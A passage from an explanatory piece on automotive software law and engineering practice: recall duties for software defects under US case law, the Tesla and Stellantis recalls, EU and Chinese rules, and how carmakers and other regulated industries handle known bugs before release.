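The second argument is that the maker remains liable. Under US law, meeting a federal safety standard (FMVSS) doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit over an unsafe design. Bowman and Brooke, a law firm with an automotive practice, expects injured people's lawyers to blame defects in the braking system for rear-end crashes in cars that meet FMVSS 127. The firm also reports many warranty claims over unnecessary warnings and braking. A company that expects such claims has a strong reason to do more than the track tests require.

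But makers in Europe are liable too. EU law has long held producers responsible for harm from defective products without requiring the victim to prove negligence, and approval by an authority does not remove that responsibility. A newer EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly includes software. Liability gives makers a reason to be careful under either system, so it is a reason to do without an outside check only if the check makes companies or courts complacent.

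Crash figures don't settle whether the EU's or the United States' checks lead to safer car software. The United States has more than twice as many road deaths per person as the EU, but Americans drive more, in larger vehicles, on different roads and under different traffic laws. A fairer study would compare the same model with the same braking software in both places. But carmakers often change the software to suit each market, and dangerous failures are rare enough that even a large study could miss a real difference.

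On the available evidence, the main advantage of the UN approach seems to be that it simulates faults. A car in good order can pass every track test and still behave dangerously when a sensor fails. Examining more infotainment software would improve safety much less, except for checks of its security and safety functions.

The United States could get some of the same benefit without approving cars in advance. Makers would have kept the documents that NHTSA considered requiring in 2023, and would still have certified their own cars. Besides moving the deadline, the November 2026 proposal takes a small step in a similar direction by setting out procedures for verifying that an automatic braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver.

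## When does a software bug legally require a recall?

No U.S. agency approves a car's software before sale, so the recall is the government's main remedy for a dangerous bug. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, as amended, requires a maker to recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect or don't comply with a federal motor vehicle safety standard (FMVSS). A bug that makes the radio skip songs meets neither condition, but one that hides the rearview camera image may meet both.

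According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a carmaker that recalls vehicles must notify the agency, owners and dealers, fix the vehicles free of charge and reimburse owners who have already paid for the repair. It must also send at least eight quarterly and three annual progress reports. These duties apply even if the fix is a software download, although some carmakers object to calling that a recall.

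### What counts as a defect

The Act defines a defect to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". Tesla (2021) called this definition "a bit circular" in a letter to NHTSA, and the courts had to work out what it means in practice.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, issued the first appeals ruling on the question in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*. General Motors (GM) had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. The government presented statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. GM replied that owners had overloaded their trucks with campers and other heavy bodies, and that only failures in trucks used within the limits in the owner's manual should count. The trial judge had ruled that a large number of failures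 proved a defect whatever the cause.

The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes foreseeable misuse, such as some overloading and poor maintenance, but not gross abuse. Failures from ordinary age and wear don't count, because nobody can build tires that never wear out or lights that never burn out.

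A "significant" number of failures means only more than a trivial number. NHTSA's (2016) bulletin on its enforcement powers lists other factors: how often comparable parts fail, how important the part is to safe driving, and how badly a failure could hurt someone. The government doesn't have to explain why the part fails. If screens go blank in thousands of cars and no engineer can reproduce the bug, the record of blank screens can be enough to prove a defect. Under the rule on foreseeable misuse, a maker also can't excuse a software failure because the driver pressed buttons in an unusual order or connected an old phone.

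The government can still lose, as it did when it tried in the 1980s to make GM recall its 1980 X-cars, a line of compact models, over their brakes. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restated the *Wheels* test and added that once the government has shown enough failures caused by the defect, the maker has to disprove that the whole class of vehicles has it. The appeals court upheld GM's win in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988) because the government had not shown a defect across the whole class. This is usually easier to show for software, since every car running the same version contains the same mistake, and the harder question is often whether the mistake is dangerous enough.

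### When a risk is unreasonable

The Act defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens. Courts have mostly decided whether a defect exists by how often the part has already failed, but they decide whether the risk is unreasonable by the harm it could do in the future.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), or *Pitman Arms*, concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM had sold six times as many replacements for these cars as for the models of neighboring years, and drivers lost control of the steering when the part broke. GM argued that it broke mainly during parking. Its expert predicted two injuries, one of them incapacitating, over the remaining life of the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road, and a less than 1 percent chance of a death.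 The court ruled that the government should have won without a trial, because the arms had failed while people were driving and the failure caused a loss of control.

That year, the D.C. Circuit also ruled on a defect that could cause engine fires, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), or *Carburetors*. According to NHTSA's bulletin, the court thought that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many when the danger was so plain.

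NHTSA uses such rulings to list defects that it may treat as safety-related even if they are likely to cause few injuries. These defects make a critical component fail, start a fire, cause a loss of control, or suddenly move the driver away from the controls. Most dangerous bugs in brake or steering software fit this list, but a frozen map doesn't, so the agency has to look at what else the screen does. It can draw on a 1978 ruling on faulty windshield wipers, which treated the loss of a clear view as a safety matter.

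One passage in the bulletin states a broader rule than its source. NHTSA quotes *Pitman Arms* for the principle that a defect which "is systematic and is prevalent in a particular class" of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk. Taken literally, this would cover nearly every bug, since all software faults are systematic. But the quote comes from Judge Leventhal's partial dissent, not the court's opinion, and NHTSA omits a condition. Leventhal was describing a systematic defect that leads to failures "in a vital component", and he would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless. A bug that scrambles album covers in a million cars is systematic but doesn't affect a vital component.

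### A defect can exist before anything fails

Counting failures makes sense for a wheel, whose weakness may only become apparent when it breaks, but an engineer can sometimes find a software mistake by reading the code. Under its 2016 bulletin, NHTSA considers a hazard in software or another electronic system a defect once somebody knows its root cause, even if the system has never failed on the road.

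Suppose a supplier's engineer discovers that the brake software ignores the pedal for two seconds if a wheel sensor fails during a hard stop. Even if no driver has reported the problem, NHTSA's view is that the defect already exists and that losing the brakes is serious enough to require a recall. If the engineer instead finds a bug that will eventually delete the driver's saved radio stations, that is also a defect, but it doesn't require a recall because it puts nobody at risk.

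NHTSA also treats software as motor vehicle equipment, including updates that owners install later, so the Act covers suppliers as well as carmakers. A program on a phone or another device outside the car might also count in some circumstances if it connects to the car's systems.

The bulletin is nonbinding guidance. NHTSA received 35 submissions on its draft and, after some commenters asked for more study of software and cybersecurity, limited the final version to automated safety technologies such as automatic emergency braking. The main rulings behind its account of defects concern wheels, steering arms, carburetors, wipers and seats, so a carmaker could argue that they don't settle the question for software. That argument would be weak for a brake bug, because the court in *Carburetors* saw no reason to wait for injuries, but stronger for a bug that requires a series of events so unlikely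 that nobody can say whether the bug will ever occur.

### Tesla's worn-out memory chips

In 2020 and 2021, Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about nearly every part of this test in a dispute over the media control unit, the computer behind the center touchscreen in the Model S and Model X. Until March 2018, Tesla built many of these cars with eight gigabytes of flash memory in the unit.

Flash memory wears out as it is erased and rewritten, and each block of cells in this chip lasts about 3,000 cycles. Tesla said that driving, charging and using the display all added to the wear. At 1.4 cycles a day, the chip would last just under six years. After that the unit could no longer keep its files intact, and the screen could go black. The software's routine writing wore out the hardware, and Tesla later extended the chip's expected life with an update.

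When the screen went black, drivers lost the rearview image as well as music and maps. They could also lose the controls for defogging and defrosting the windshield, the clicking of the turn signals, and some alerts from Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

NHTSA opened an investigation in June 2020 and upgraded it in November, when it covered about 158,000 cars. Tesla had supplied more than 52,000 complaints, field reports and repair claims, which NHTSA reduced to 12,588 separate incidents by removing duplicates. In Model S cars from 2012 to 2015, 14 to 17 percent of the units had failed, compared with 2 to 4 percent in later cars. Tesla confirmed that every unit would eventually fail. It expected replacements to peak in early 2022 and to be nearly complete by 2028.

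On January 13, 2021, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla to request a recall. It argued that five or six years was too short a life for a part that provides safety functions, since cars last much longer. It gave the average age of cars on the road as about 12 years, but the footnote had a placeholder instead of a source. It also found a much higher failure rate than in earlier recalls over similar problems, many of which it listed. Nine of the listed recalls involved rearview images. Six of those were for violations of a safety standard, and three were for safety defects reported by the maker. One of the three was a Maserati recall over an entertainment module that could shut off the camera in freezing weather.

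Tesla replied two weeks later. Relying mainly on *Wheels*, it argued that failures from age and wear are not defects and that the memory had worn out at the rate the industry expected. It wrote that designing complex electronics to last as long as the car might be impossible and would certainly cost too much. It said it knew of no accidents or injuries, and that drivers with a black screen could still look over their shoulders. It considered the recalls on NHTSA's list no guide because most came from software errors, loose connections or manufacturing problems. Tesla had already sent out updates that dealt with the consequences of the failures, and 88 percent of the affected US cars had installed them.

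The legal question was whether the chip's failure was a defect or ordinary wear, like a tire's. Tesla had a point that *Wheels* does not require parts to last forever, and NHTSA gave no evidence that other makers' memory chips lasted longer. But drivers can see tires wearing out and expect to replace them. Few would expect to replace a memory chip, and until Tesla added an alert in late 2020, the car didn't warn them that the chip was nearly worn out. The *Wheels* court had excluded wear because making tires and bulbs that never wear out seemed infeasible. That reason is weaker here, since by 2018 Tesla was fitting a 64-gigabyte chip that lasted longer.

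The updates were a better defense because they kept the rearview image, the chimes and the exterior lighting controls working after the chip wore out, and made the defroster start by itself on later drives. In a car that had them, a worn-out chip was much closer to an ordinary infotainment fault. NHTSA still considered the updates "procedurally and substantively insufficient", because federal law requires a recall to remedy a safety defect. Owners whose cars miss a silent update don't learn from it what is wrong, and 12 percent of the cars had missed it.

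Tesla agreed to a recall without accepting that there was a defect. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-035* (2021) covers 134,951 cars, fewer than the investigation did, and excludes those whose owners had upgraded to a newer computer. Tesla offered to replace, for free, the circuit board that held the chip and to refund owners who had paid for the work. The company named no violated safety standard. The FMVSS apply to new vehicles, and Tesla's cars had met them on delivery. Tesla built the last affected car two months before rearview images became required on every new car.

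When NHTSA closed the investigation in May 2024, it listed 15,949 incidents, of which 1,027 came from complaints to the agency and the rest from Tesla. None involved a crash, fire, injury or death. This gives limited support to Tesla's view that the risk was small. By the 3/T rule, 15,949 failures without a crash rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above about one in 5,300 failures. At that rate, there could still have been about 25 crashes if all 134,951 chips had failed, though the true number might well have been zero. The calculation also assumes that Tesla or NHTSA would have heard about every crash, but a driver who backs into a post may not think to blame the screen.

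NHTSA's defect finding remained tentative and no court ruled on it, so the case shows what the agency will ask for but not what a judge would order.

### How FMVSS 111 turns a radio bug into a violation

If a car violates a safety standard, the maker must recall it even if the failure is rare and no one can show that it will cause an injury. The maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption if the violation is inconsequential for safety, as a misprinted label might be.

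For rearview images, Congress had already decided that the danger justified a rule. In 2007 it passed a law ordering NHTSA to improve drivers' view behind the car. The law is named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father accidentally backed over him. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) carried out the order by changing FMVSS 111, which until then had dealt with mirrors. Drivers must be able to see an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle.

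NHTSA expected rearview cameras to prevent 28 to 33 percent of backover deaths, saving 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had one, around 2054. Adding cameras to vehicles that would not otherwise have had them would cost $546 to $620 million a year, while the benefits NHTSA could express in dollars came to only $265 to $396 million. The agency argued that these figures left out part of the value, since the victims are often small children and people with disabilities.

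The requirements are specific enough that an ordinary display bug can break them. The examples below apply eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, the current text of the rule, to faults that any screen might have:

| What the screen does | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|
| Shows the image three seconds after the driver selects reverse | The image must appear within two seconds |
| Opens with a zoomed view from the last trip that cuts off part of the required area | Each reversing maneuver must start with the required view |
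| Drops the image while the car is still reversing | The image must stay until the driver changes the view or leaves reverse |
| Keeps showing the image as the car drives away | The image must disappear after the maneuver ends |

The last requirement lets the maker choose whether the maneuver ends when the car, now moving forward, reaches 10 miles per hour, has gone 10 meters or has driven for 10 seconds. The rule covers vehicles weighing up to 4,536 kilograms fully loaded, and all new ones have had to comply since May 1, 2018.

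A car can violate the standard without malfunctioning. Two recalls on NHTSA's list for Tesla, by BMW and Nissan, covered cars whose settings let the driver adjust the camera display until the image disappeared. The software did what its designers intended, so a hazard analysis based on malfunctions could easily have missed the problem.

### The Stellantis and Ram recalls of 2026

The radio bug in Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles led to a recall in August 2026 because of FMVSS 111. In its recall report to NHTSA, FCA US cites the clause that requires the rearview image at the start of every reversing maneuver. The report covers 844,027 US vehicles, slightly fewer than the 848,511 in Carscoops' *Nearly A Million Stellantis Vehicles Have A Camera Problem*, which was published before NHTSA posted the report.

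The remedy is new radio software, which owners receive over the air or a dealer installs from a USB stick. CBS News' *Stellantis recalls nearly 850,000 vehicles in U.S. over rearview camera issue* reports that the company advised drivers to watch their surroundings and use their mirrors until then. Stellantis knew of no accidents or injuries, and it didn't have to estimate how many drivers had lost the image or how many people might be hurt, because a violation was enough to require a recall.

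FCA US would have had more to dispute under the defect test. NHTSA's figure of 58 to 69 lives saved a year assumes that all of the roughly 250 million light vehicles in the fleet have cameras. At that rate, if none of the 844,027 recalled vehicles ever showed the image, there would be about one extra death every four or five years. The image probably failed only some of the time, which would lower the risk, but the risk could be higher if drivers have come to rely on the camera and check their mirrors less. A court that followed *Carburetors* might still find even one such death unreasonable.

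On September 1, FCA US reported another recall for the same kind of failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V560* (FCA US, 2026) covers 239,131 Ram 1500 pickups from the 2025 and 2026 model years, built between October 2023 and February 2026. It cites the same clause of FMVSS 111, names the same radio supplier, Harman Becker, and again gives a software update as the remedy. Thomhave (2026) reports in *FCA US recalls 239K Ram 1500 pickup trucks over backup camera failure* that the two recalls are separate. FCA US had also opened separate investigations, starting with the one into the 239,131 trucks.

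### Five working days

A federal regulation gives a maker five working days to report to NHTSA after it determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or violates a standard. The clock starts with the maker's decision, not with the first complaint or the first engineer to suspect a problem. The two recalls show how much can happen before it starts:

| Step in 2026 | 844,027 vehicles of various models | 239,131 Ram 1500 pickups |
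|---|---|---|
| FCA US opens an investigation | May 7 | March 17 |
| Its safety staff recognize a possible violation | July 15 | August 5 |
| A company committee determines that there is a violation | August 6 | August 26 |
| FCA US reports to NHTSA | apparently August 13 | September 1 |

The published report for the larger recall is dated August 25, but its notification schedule is dated August 13, five working days after the decision. The later date is probably from a revision. If so, the company met the deadline both times, although it took 91 days to decide in the first case and 162 in the second.

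Some delay is reasonable, because engineers have to find out whether the radio or the camera is at fault, and production staff have to work out which vehicles contain the faulty version. But factories kept building vehicles with the faulty software during the investigation of the larger group. The last affected Jeep Cherokee was built on August 5, three weeks after the safety staff recognized a possible violation and one day before the committee's decision.

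In 1983, in another case against GM, a federal judge in Washington held that a carmaker can't escape its duties, including the deadline, by declining to decide whether a defect exists. If it should have determined that its cars were unsafe, the law treats it as though it had. In practice, NHTSA has to work out from internal records when the company knew enough, which usually means years of argument about emails and meeting minutes.

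### The EU and China

The EU's framework regulation on type approval requires a maker to correct, withdraw or recall vehicles that don't conform to the law or to their approval. The maker must also act if a vehicle conforms but poses a serious risk to health or safety, and must then inform the authorities immediately. National authorities can order measures, and the European Commission can extend them across the EU. These grounds resemble the American ones, but non-conformity is broader under type approval. A car can fail to conform because its braking software is not the version the authority approved, even if the new version brakes just as well.

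China combines both grounds in one definition. Under a State Council regulation in force since 2013, a defect is a problem of design, manufacture or labeling that is common to a batch, model or type of vehicle. It must also either breach safety standards or create some other unreasonable danger to people or property. Software problems almost always meet the batch condition. In February 2021, Tesla recalled 36,126 imported Model S and Model X cars in China over the same memory wear.

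### Bugs that need no recall

Most infotainment bugs are neither safety defects nor violations, so owners must rely on contract and consumer law for a remedy. The first remedy is the maker's warranty, which in the United States commonly covers the whole car for three years or 36,000 miles. Under it, a dealer will usually install newer software for free. After it expires, the maker may still send free updates, but it rarely has to.

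If many cars have the same problem, the maker may issue a technical service bulletin, which tells dealers how to recognize and fix it. Makers must send NHTSA copies of what they write to dealers about defects, including defects that don't affect safety, and the agency makes the bulletins public. But the maker doesn't have to write to every owner, so a driver who doesn't complain may never hear of the fix.

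The Tesla case shows what owners gain from a recall. Before the recall, Tesla had started a program to repair or replace the worn-out memory under an adjusted warranty. The recall added letters to all affected owners, free replacement before the chip failed, federal monitoring, and refunds. By the end of its investigation, NHTSA had counted 4,746 replacements outside the warranty, and owners had presumably paid for many of them.

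State lemon laws require a carmaker to replace or buy back a new car that the dealer can't fix. The details vary, but the defect generally has to substantially reduce the car's use, value or safety. A screen that crashes every day might qualify, but a playlist that loads slowly almost certainly would not. The maker must also have had a fair number of chances to repair the car. Within the first 18 months or 18,000 miles, California presumes that this condition is met after four repair attempts, two if the defect could kill or seriously injure someone, or more than 30 days in the workshop.

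When many owners share smaller losses, a few can bring a class action on behalf of the rest. In 2019 Ford agreed to pay $17 million to settle one over MyFord Touch, an infotainment system that owners said froze, crashed and went blank. Each owner's payment depended largely on how often the car had already been in for software repairs.

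## May a carmaker release software with bugs it knows about?

Carmakers may release software with known bugs, and they routinely do. For maps and music this is mostly a commercial decision. For brakes, steering and airbags, a company that follows ISO 26262 must first fix the bug or show that it doesn't create an unreasonable risk. Whichever software is involved, under US law a carmaker may not sell a new car that it knows violates a safety standard, and dealers may not deliver a new car under recall until it is fixed.

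Companies don't fix every bug before release, because any fix can break something that worked. Leaving in a harmless bug that the engineers understand can be safer than rushing a correction. For example, if a supplier corrects a misspelled menu the night before production starts, the factory installs a version nobody has fully tested.

### From the bug report to the release meeting

If the map freezes while a tester is driving a prototype, the tester files a report, which should contain much the same information everywhere. One public example is Eclipse S-CORE's *Problem Resolution Guideline*, under which a bug report should describe the cause and the effect, how to reproduce the problem, how often it occurs and which version has it. S-CORE is an open-source project for the core software of cars, with support from BMW and Mercedes-Benz, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Eclipse Foundation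 announces 0.5 release of S-CORE for software-defined vehicles*.

Reproducing a bug is often the hardest part of fixing it. An engineer who can make the map freeze at will can find the faulty code and check that the correction works. If the map freezes only once a month, the engineer may have to guess the cause from a log file.

The reporter also classes the bug as minor, major, critical or blocker, and states separately whether it affects safety and at which ASIL. The bug in S-CORE's sample report, a missing safety and security label, is classed as minor but marked as affecting safety. A radio that never switches on would be a blocker with no effect on safety.

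To judge a bug's effect on safety, engineers trace the faulty code to its requirements and from there to a safety goal. Map software normally has no safety goal, but they still have to check whether a map freeze can spread to something that has one. A more senior developer then accepts or rejects the bug report and names the release that should contain the fix. The team can fix the bug now, find a workaround, defer the fix to a later version, or document why the software may stay as it is.

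Carmakers have limited time to get known bugs fixed before release. *Best Practice Guideline Software Release* (Bauer, Bunzel et al., 2015), published by the German manufacturers' association ZVEI, describes how suppliers deliver software to a carmaker in rounds. The rounds are two to four months apart at the start of a project and two to six weeks apart shortly before production. Unplanned bug fixes between rounds can delay the final release, so the guideline recommends planning time for them from the start. Once testing of a round is under way, the carmaker accepts extra deliveries only for "show stoppers", and after a fixed date it accepts none.

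The guideline also describes a maturity index, which adds up points for every open issue, including missing features and requested changes:

| Status | Show stopper | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or under analysis | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Open or being implemented | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| In testing | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Closed or rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A falling total means less work remains, but the total is a poor measure of danger. A show stopper whose fix is still being tested counts the same as a new minor bug. Rejecting a report also lowers the total as much as fixing the bug, so a manager under pressure could lower it without improving the software.

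At the release meeting, people from development, testing, quality and safety management each make a recommendation, and authorized managers then release the software for a stated use. The guideline gives three examples: trained drivers on a closed track, a restricted group on public roads, and unrestricted use. Known bugs can therefore be acceptable in a test car but not in a customer's. But companies still have to comply with the safety standard ISO 26262 when they test early vehicles, according to ZVEI's guideline on safety-related software.

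### What a release note must state

The supplier hands over a release note with the software. Bauer and colleagues recommend that it state:

- whether the release is restricted, and the cause of the restriction
- the purpose of the release, such as a test run
- known issues, which they define as known faults that nobody has rectified
- known issues in modules that came from other companies
- change requests that are still open
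- the functions and changes that the release contains

If the supplier has completed only part of a planned function, it should also describe the resulting limitations. If it hasn't thoroughly tested one configuration, it can state in the note that the carmaker must not use that configuration on public roads.

These are recommendations, which a carmaker can make binding by putting them in the contract. They depend on what the supplier knows. Bauer and colleagues warn that open-source projects often don't report their issues reliably, so an empty list may only mean that nobody recorded the issues.

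A carmaker can't tell from a list of bugs alone which ones matter. Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Release Note*, a template, requires a justification of the safety impact of every known issue and the security impact of every known vulnerability. It also warns that the note doesn't release the software for production, because the project hasn't done a safety assessment. The carmaker has to judge each bug again in its own car, where a late signal may go to a dashboard light or to the brakes.

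### Safety anomalies

In ISO 26262, a "safety anomaly" is a condition that departs from what engineers expect and could lead to harm. A bug can be one, but Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Guideline* also counts departures from the development process that affect safety, such as a skipped review. ISO lists the management of safety anomalies as one of the main additions in the 2018 edition.

Omnex's training course *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019) sets out the rules. The company must report each anomaly to the people responsible for functional safety, then analyze and resolve it in good time. It may treat the anomaly as closed only if it has taken an adequate safety measure and verified that the measure works, or has evaluated the anomaly and concluded that it isn't an unreasonable risk. The company must record its reasons and have them reviewed. An anomaly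 that meets neither condition goes to someone with more authority, such as the project manager.

So even safety-critical software can go on sale with a known, uncorrected bug. The second route depends on the word "unreasonable", which the standard doesn't define with a number. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the definition as a risk judged unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Two careful teams could apply that to the same bug and disagree, much as the groups in the pod experiment disagreed about ASILs. The review is the main protection, and it works only if the reviewer is free to delay the launch.

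A company doesn't have to halt everything while it works on an anomaly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the self-driving car company sorted potential safety issues by remaining risk. It acted promptly on the higher-risk ones and could schedule work on the others.

### Two bugs that appear once a month

If a car's map freezes once a month and its brake message arrives late once in ten million cycles, the two bugs can happen about equally often. A control unit that sends 100 messages a second completes ten million cycles in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day will therefore have a late message about once every four weeks.

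Engineers might find that a car's map program freezes for 20 seconds and then restarts when a phone connects during a route calculation. The program runs in its own partition, so the speed display and the rearview image would keep working. Nobody would be hurt, and the driver could still read road signs. In a fleet of 500,000 cars, the bug would cause half a million freezes a month, and some drivers would complain to a dealer. That is a good reason to fix the bug soon, but not to stop production. The team would list the freeze as a known issue, tell dealers that the map restarts by itself, and put the correction in the next update.

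The answer changes if the bug freezes the whole screen. By the earlier estimate, drivers spend about 0.8 percent of their driving time in reverse, so about 4,000 of the half million monthly freezes would start while a car was backing up. The rearview image could then stop while the car was still reversing, which FMVSS 111 forbids. The carmaker would have to fix the same faulty line of code before selling the cars.

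Suppose a car has electrically operated brakes, and a message carries the position of the pedal to the brake controller every 10 milliseconds. If one message is 10 milliseconds late, the controller can use the previous one. A car at 120 km/h travels 33 centimeters in that time, so the driver notices nothing. If the messages stop for half a second, the car travels almost 17 meters before the brakes respond to a change at the pedal.

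The engineers therefore need to know how late the message can be, which they can't work out from an average rate. A delay usually has a cause, such as an overloaded processor, and the same overload may hold up the next two messages as well. Three late messages in a row would practically never happen if each delay were an independent event with a chance of one in ten million.

The rate also may not show when the delay occurs. If the processor is overloaded only during an emergency stop, when stability control is working too, a driver who makes one such stop a month could get a late message every time, even though the average would still be one in ten million.

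Ordinary quality methods handle this badly. The industry's usual method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), includes a rating of how often a cause is likely to occur, which suits a part that wears out. VDA writes that FMEA has limitations in evaluating software risks. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns that unrealistically low estimates for software failures can lead to the wrong protective measures. Where a worst-case assumption is appropriate, it advises setting the probability of the software failure to 1. Brake engineers following this advice would assume the message is late at the worst moment and work out what the car does.

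They can close the anomaly in one of three ways:

- They find the cause, correct it and verify the correction.
- They add a safety measure, such as a timer that makes the controller switch to a second pedal sensor after three missing messages, and test it by delaying messages on purpose.
- They prove that the delay can never exceed one cycle, show that the controller tolerates three, and document why the risk is acceptable.

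Leaving a known bug in the car can be the right choice, but writing "rare, fix in next update" is not enough to justify it.

Testing the correction by driving helps only a little. By the 3/T rule, it takes about 83 hours without a late message to show with 95 percent confidence that the new rate is lower than one in 28 hours. Ten test benches can do that in a working day. But there could still be one late message every month or so, so the engineers need to know the cause.

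### Bugs in feedback-loop software

The answer varies for the third kind of software, which sends data to the maker and returns something based on it. A driving score that counts potholes as hard braking won't cause a crash. But it may raise a driver's insurance premium if the insurer uses it, and EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so the maker shouldn't leave the bug unfixed for long just because it is harmless on the road.

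A retrained driver-assistance model always has known weaknesses. A new version may recognize more pedestrians by day than the old one but fewer cyclists at night. A maker that waited for a model without errors would never release one. ISO 21448 leaves the maker to show that the remaining risk is within an acceptable limit. An average over all situations isn't enough, because recognizing more pedestrians doesn't protect cyclists. The maker should check each known dangerous situation separately, and keep the old model if the new one makes the risk in any of them unacceptable.

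### MISRA deviations

Safety-critical code may also break a coding rule on purpose. MISRA C has a required guideline against dynamic memory allocation, for example, but a developer may have a good reason to allocate memory once, during startup, when the control unit can abort startup if there isn't enough. MISRA allows this only with a formal deviation.

The developer records the guideline, the place in the code, the reason for the departure, its possible consequences and the precautions. Here one precaution might be a test proving that no request can happen after startup. Someone with the authority to approve deviations then signs the record. For recurring departures, such as those a particular chip makes necessary, a company can write a permit in advance that describes when they are acceptable, and each use must fit the permit. A project may depart from advisory guidelines without a formal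 deviation.

Unlike a known bug, a deviation from a rule may occur in code that works perfectly. It is recorded because the rule was meant to prevent a type of mistake, which the developer must now prevent in some other way. ISO applies the same principle to its whole standard. A company that claims compliance must meet each requirement, show that it doesn't apply, or have an evaluated rationale for not meeting it.

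A reviewer can think carefully about ten deviations but probably not about ten thousand, and a company that imports a large body of old code may have that many.

### Defect lists that regulators can see

A carmaker's list of known bugs is usually an internal document, or one shared between a supplier and the company it supplies. Aviation and medical device regulators can see such lists before they approve a product.

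In aviation, an open problem report is a recorded problem that the company hasn't closed when the authority approves the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) tells companies to sort these problems into at least four classes. "Significant" problems could contribute to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules. "Functional" problems affect what the system does but aren't significant. The other two classes cover lapses in the process and deficient documents. A company should resolve a significant problem before approval unless it has a sufficient mitigation or justification. It also prepares a summary of the open reports, which the authority can request.

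Two of the FAA's instructions would help carmakers. Companies must look for relationships between open problems, since two bugs that are harmless alone may cause harm together. A supplier that doesn't know how its equipment will be installed must classify a problem as "significant" if it could be either "significant" or "functional". A radio supplier that followed this rule would have to treat a slow video channel as serious, because a carmaker might use it for the rearview image.

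Following the guidance is one accepted way to satisfy the airworthiness rules, but the guidance isn't binding in itself. It covers only systems that could contribute to major failures or worse, so it probably leaves out most seatback entertainment.

In guidance from 2023, the FDA recommends that a company applying to sell a medical device with software include a list of unresolved anomalies. For each one, the company should describe the defect, how it was found and, where possible, its root cause. It should also evaluate the effect on safety and effectiveness, including how people use the device, and explain why it chose not to fix the bug. Where appropriate, it should tell users about workarounds. The recommendation applies to both of the FDA's documentation levels, so it includes devices such as forehead thermometers, whose software the FDA considers unlikely to cause serious injury. A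 thermometer maker may therefore give a regulator more information about known bugs than a carmaker gives about those in its brake software.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes vehicles, is stricter about a narrower class of defects. From December 2027, makers may not put products it covers on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could use under practical conditions. A maker could still release an app that it knows freezes, but not one that it knows lets a stranger take over the device through an oversized picture, even if it promised an update the next day.

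| Product | What the maker has to do about known defects before sale | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems (FAA guidance) | Resolve or justify the significant ones | Affected companies, and the FAA on request |
| Medical devices (FDA guidance) | Evaluate each one and explain why it remains | The FDA, in the application |
| Connected products (Cyber Resilience Act) | Remove known exploitable vulnerabilities | Market authorities on request, in the technical file |
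| Cars (ISO 26262, voluntary) | Resolve or justify safety anomalies | The company, its customers and its assessors |

No major vehicle regulator appears to require a list of known software defects before sale. The UN braking rules come closest, but they require an analysis of what would happen if a part failed, not a list of the bugs the maker has found. The UN cybersecurity regulation requires makers to deal within a reasonable time with vulnerabilities that need a response, but it does not ban sales in the meantime. In the United States, makers regularly send NHTSA counts of complaints, claims and warranty repairs, but only after the cars are on the road.

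A list of known bugs would take little extra work for a company that follows ISO 26262, because it already has the anomalies and its reasons for closing them. An examiner could pick a few and ask to see the evidence. However, companies might record fewer problems if a regulator were going to read them, and an authority that asked for everything would receive too many infotainment bugs to review. The FAA's approach largely avoids the second problem, since it covers only systems that matter and provides a summary on request. That approach would fit type approval better than the American system for cars, where no official looks at a car before sale.

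### When a bug report becomes evidence

A good bug report includes the cause, the effect and whether safety is affected, which are the facts a regulator needs to show that a company knew about a defect. NHTSA counts a software hazard as a defect once somebody knows its root cause, so an engineer who fills in the cause may be recording when the hazard became a defect in the agency's view.

A carmaker can fix a bug without a recall if no car with the software has left the factory. But carmakers reuse code, so when a tester finds a bug that delays a brake message in next year's model, the same bug may be in cars that people are already driving. If the maker decides those cars are unsafe, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. The people deciding whether to release the new software therefore have to consider the older cars too. The FAA advises companies to share problem reports between products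 for much the same reason.

A 1983 ruling against GM established that delaying a decision about a defect is a poor defense. In 2014 GM paid a $35 million civil penalty for reporting faulty ignition switches too late, years after its engineers first noticed trouble. Fiat Chrysler's own chronology shows that it had known about the Jeep weakness for 18 months.

Injured people can use the same records. In an American lawsuit, the victim's lawyers can demand internal documents, and an entry reading "brakes may respond late, defer" would be powerful evidence that the company knowingly accepted the risk. It can also expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish. US evidence rules generally stop a victim from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, but this protection doesn't cover a bug report written before the accident. The new EU product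 liability directive lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. It also keeps the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, which fails if the maker had already discovered it.

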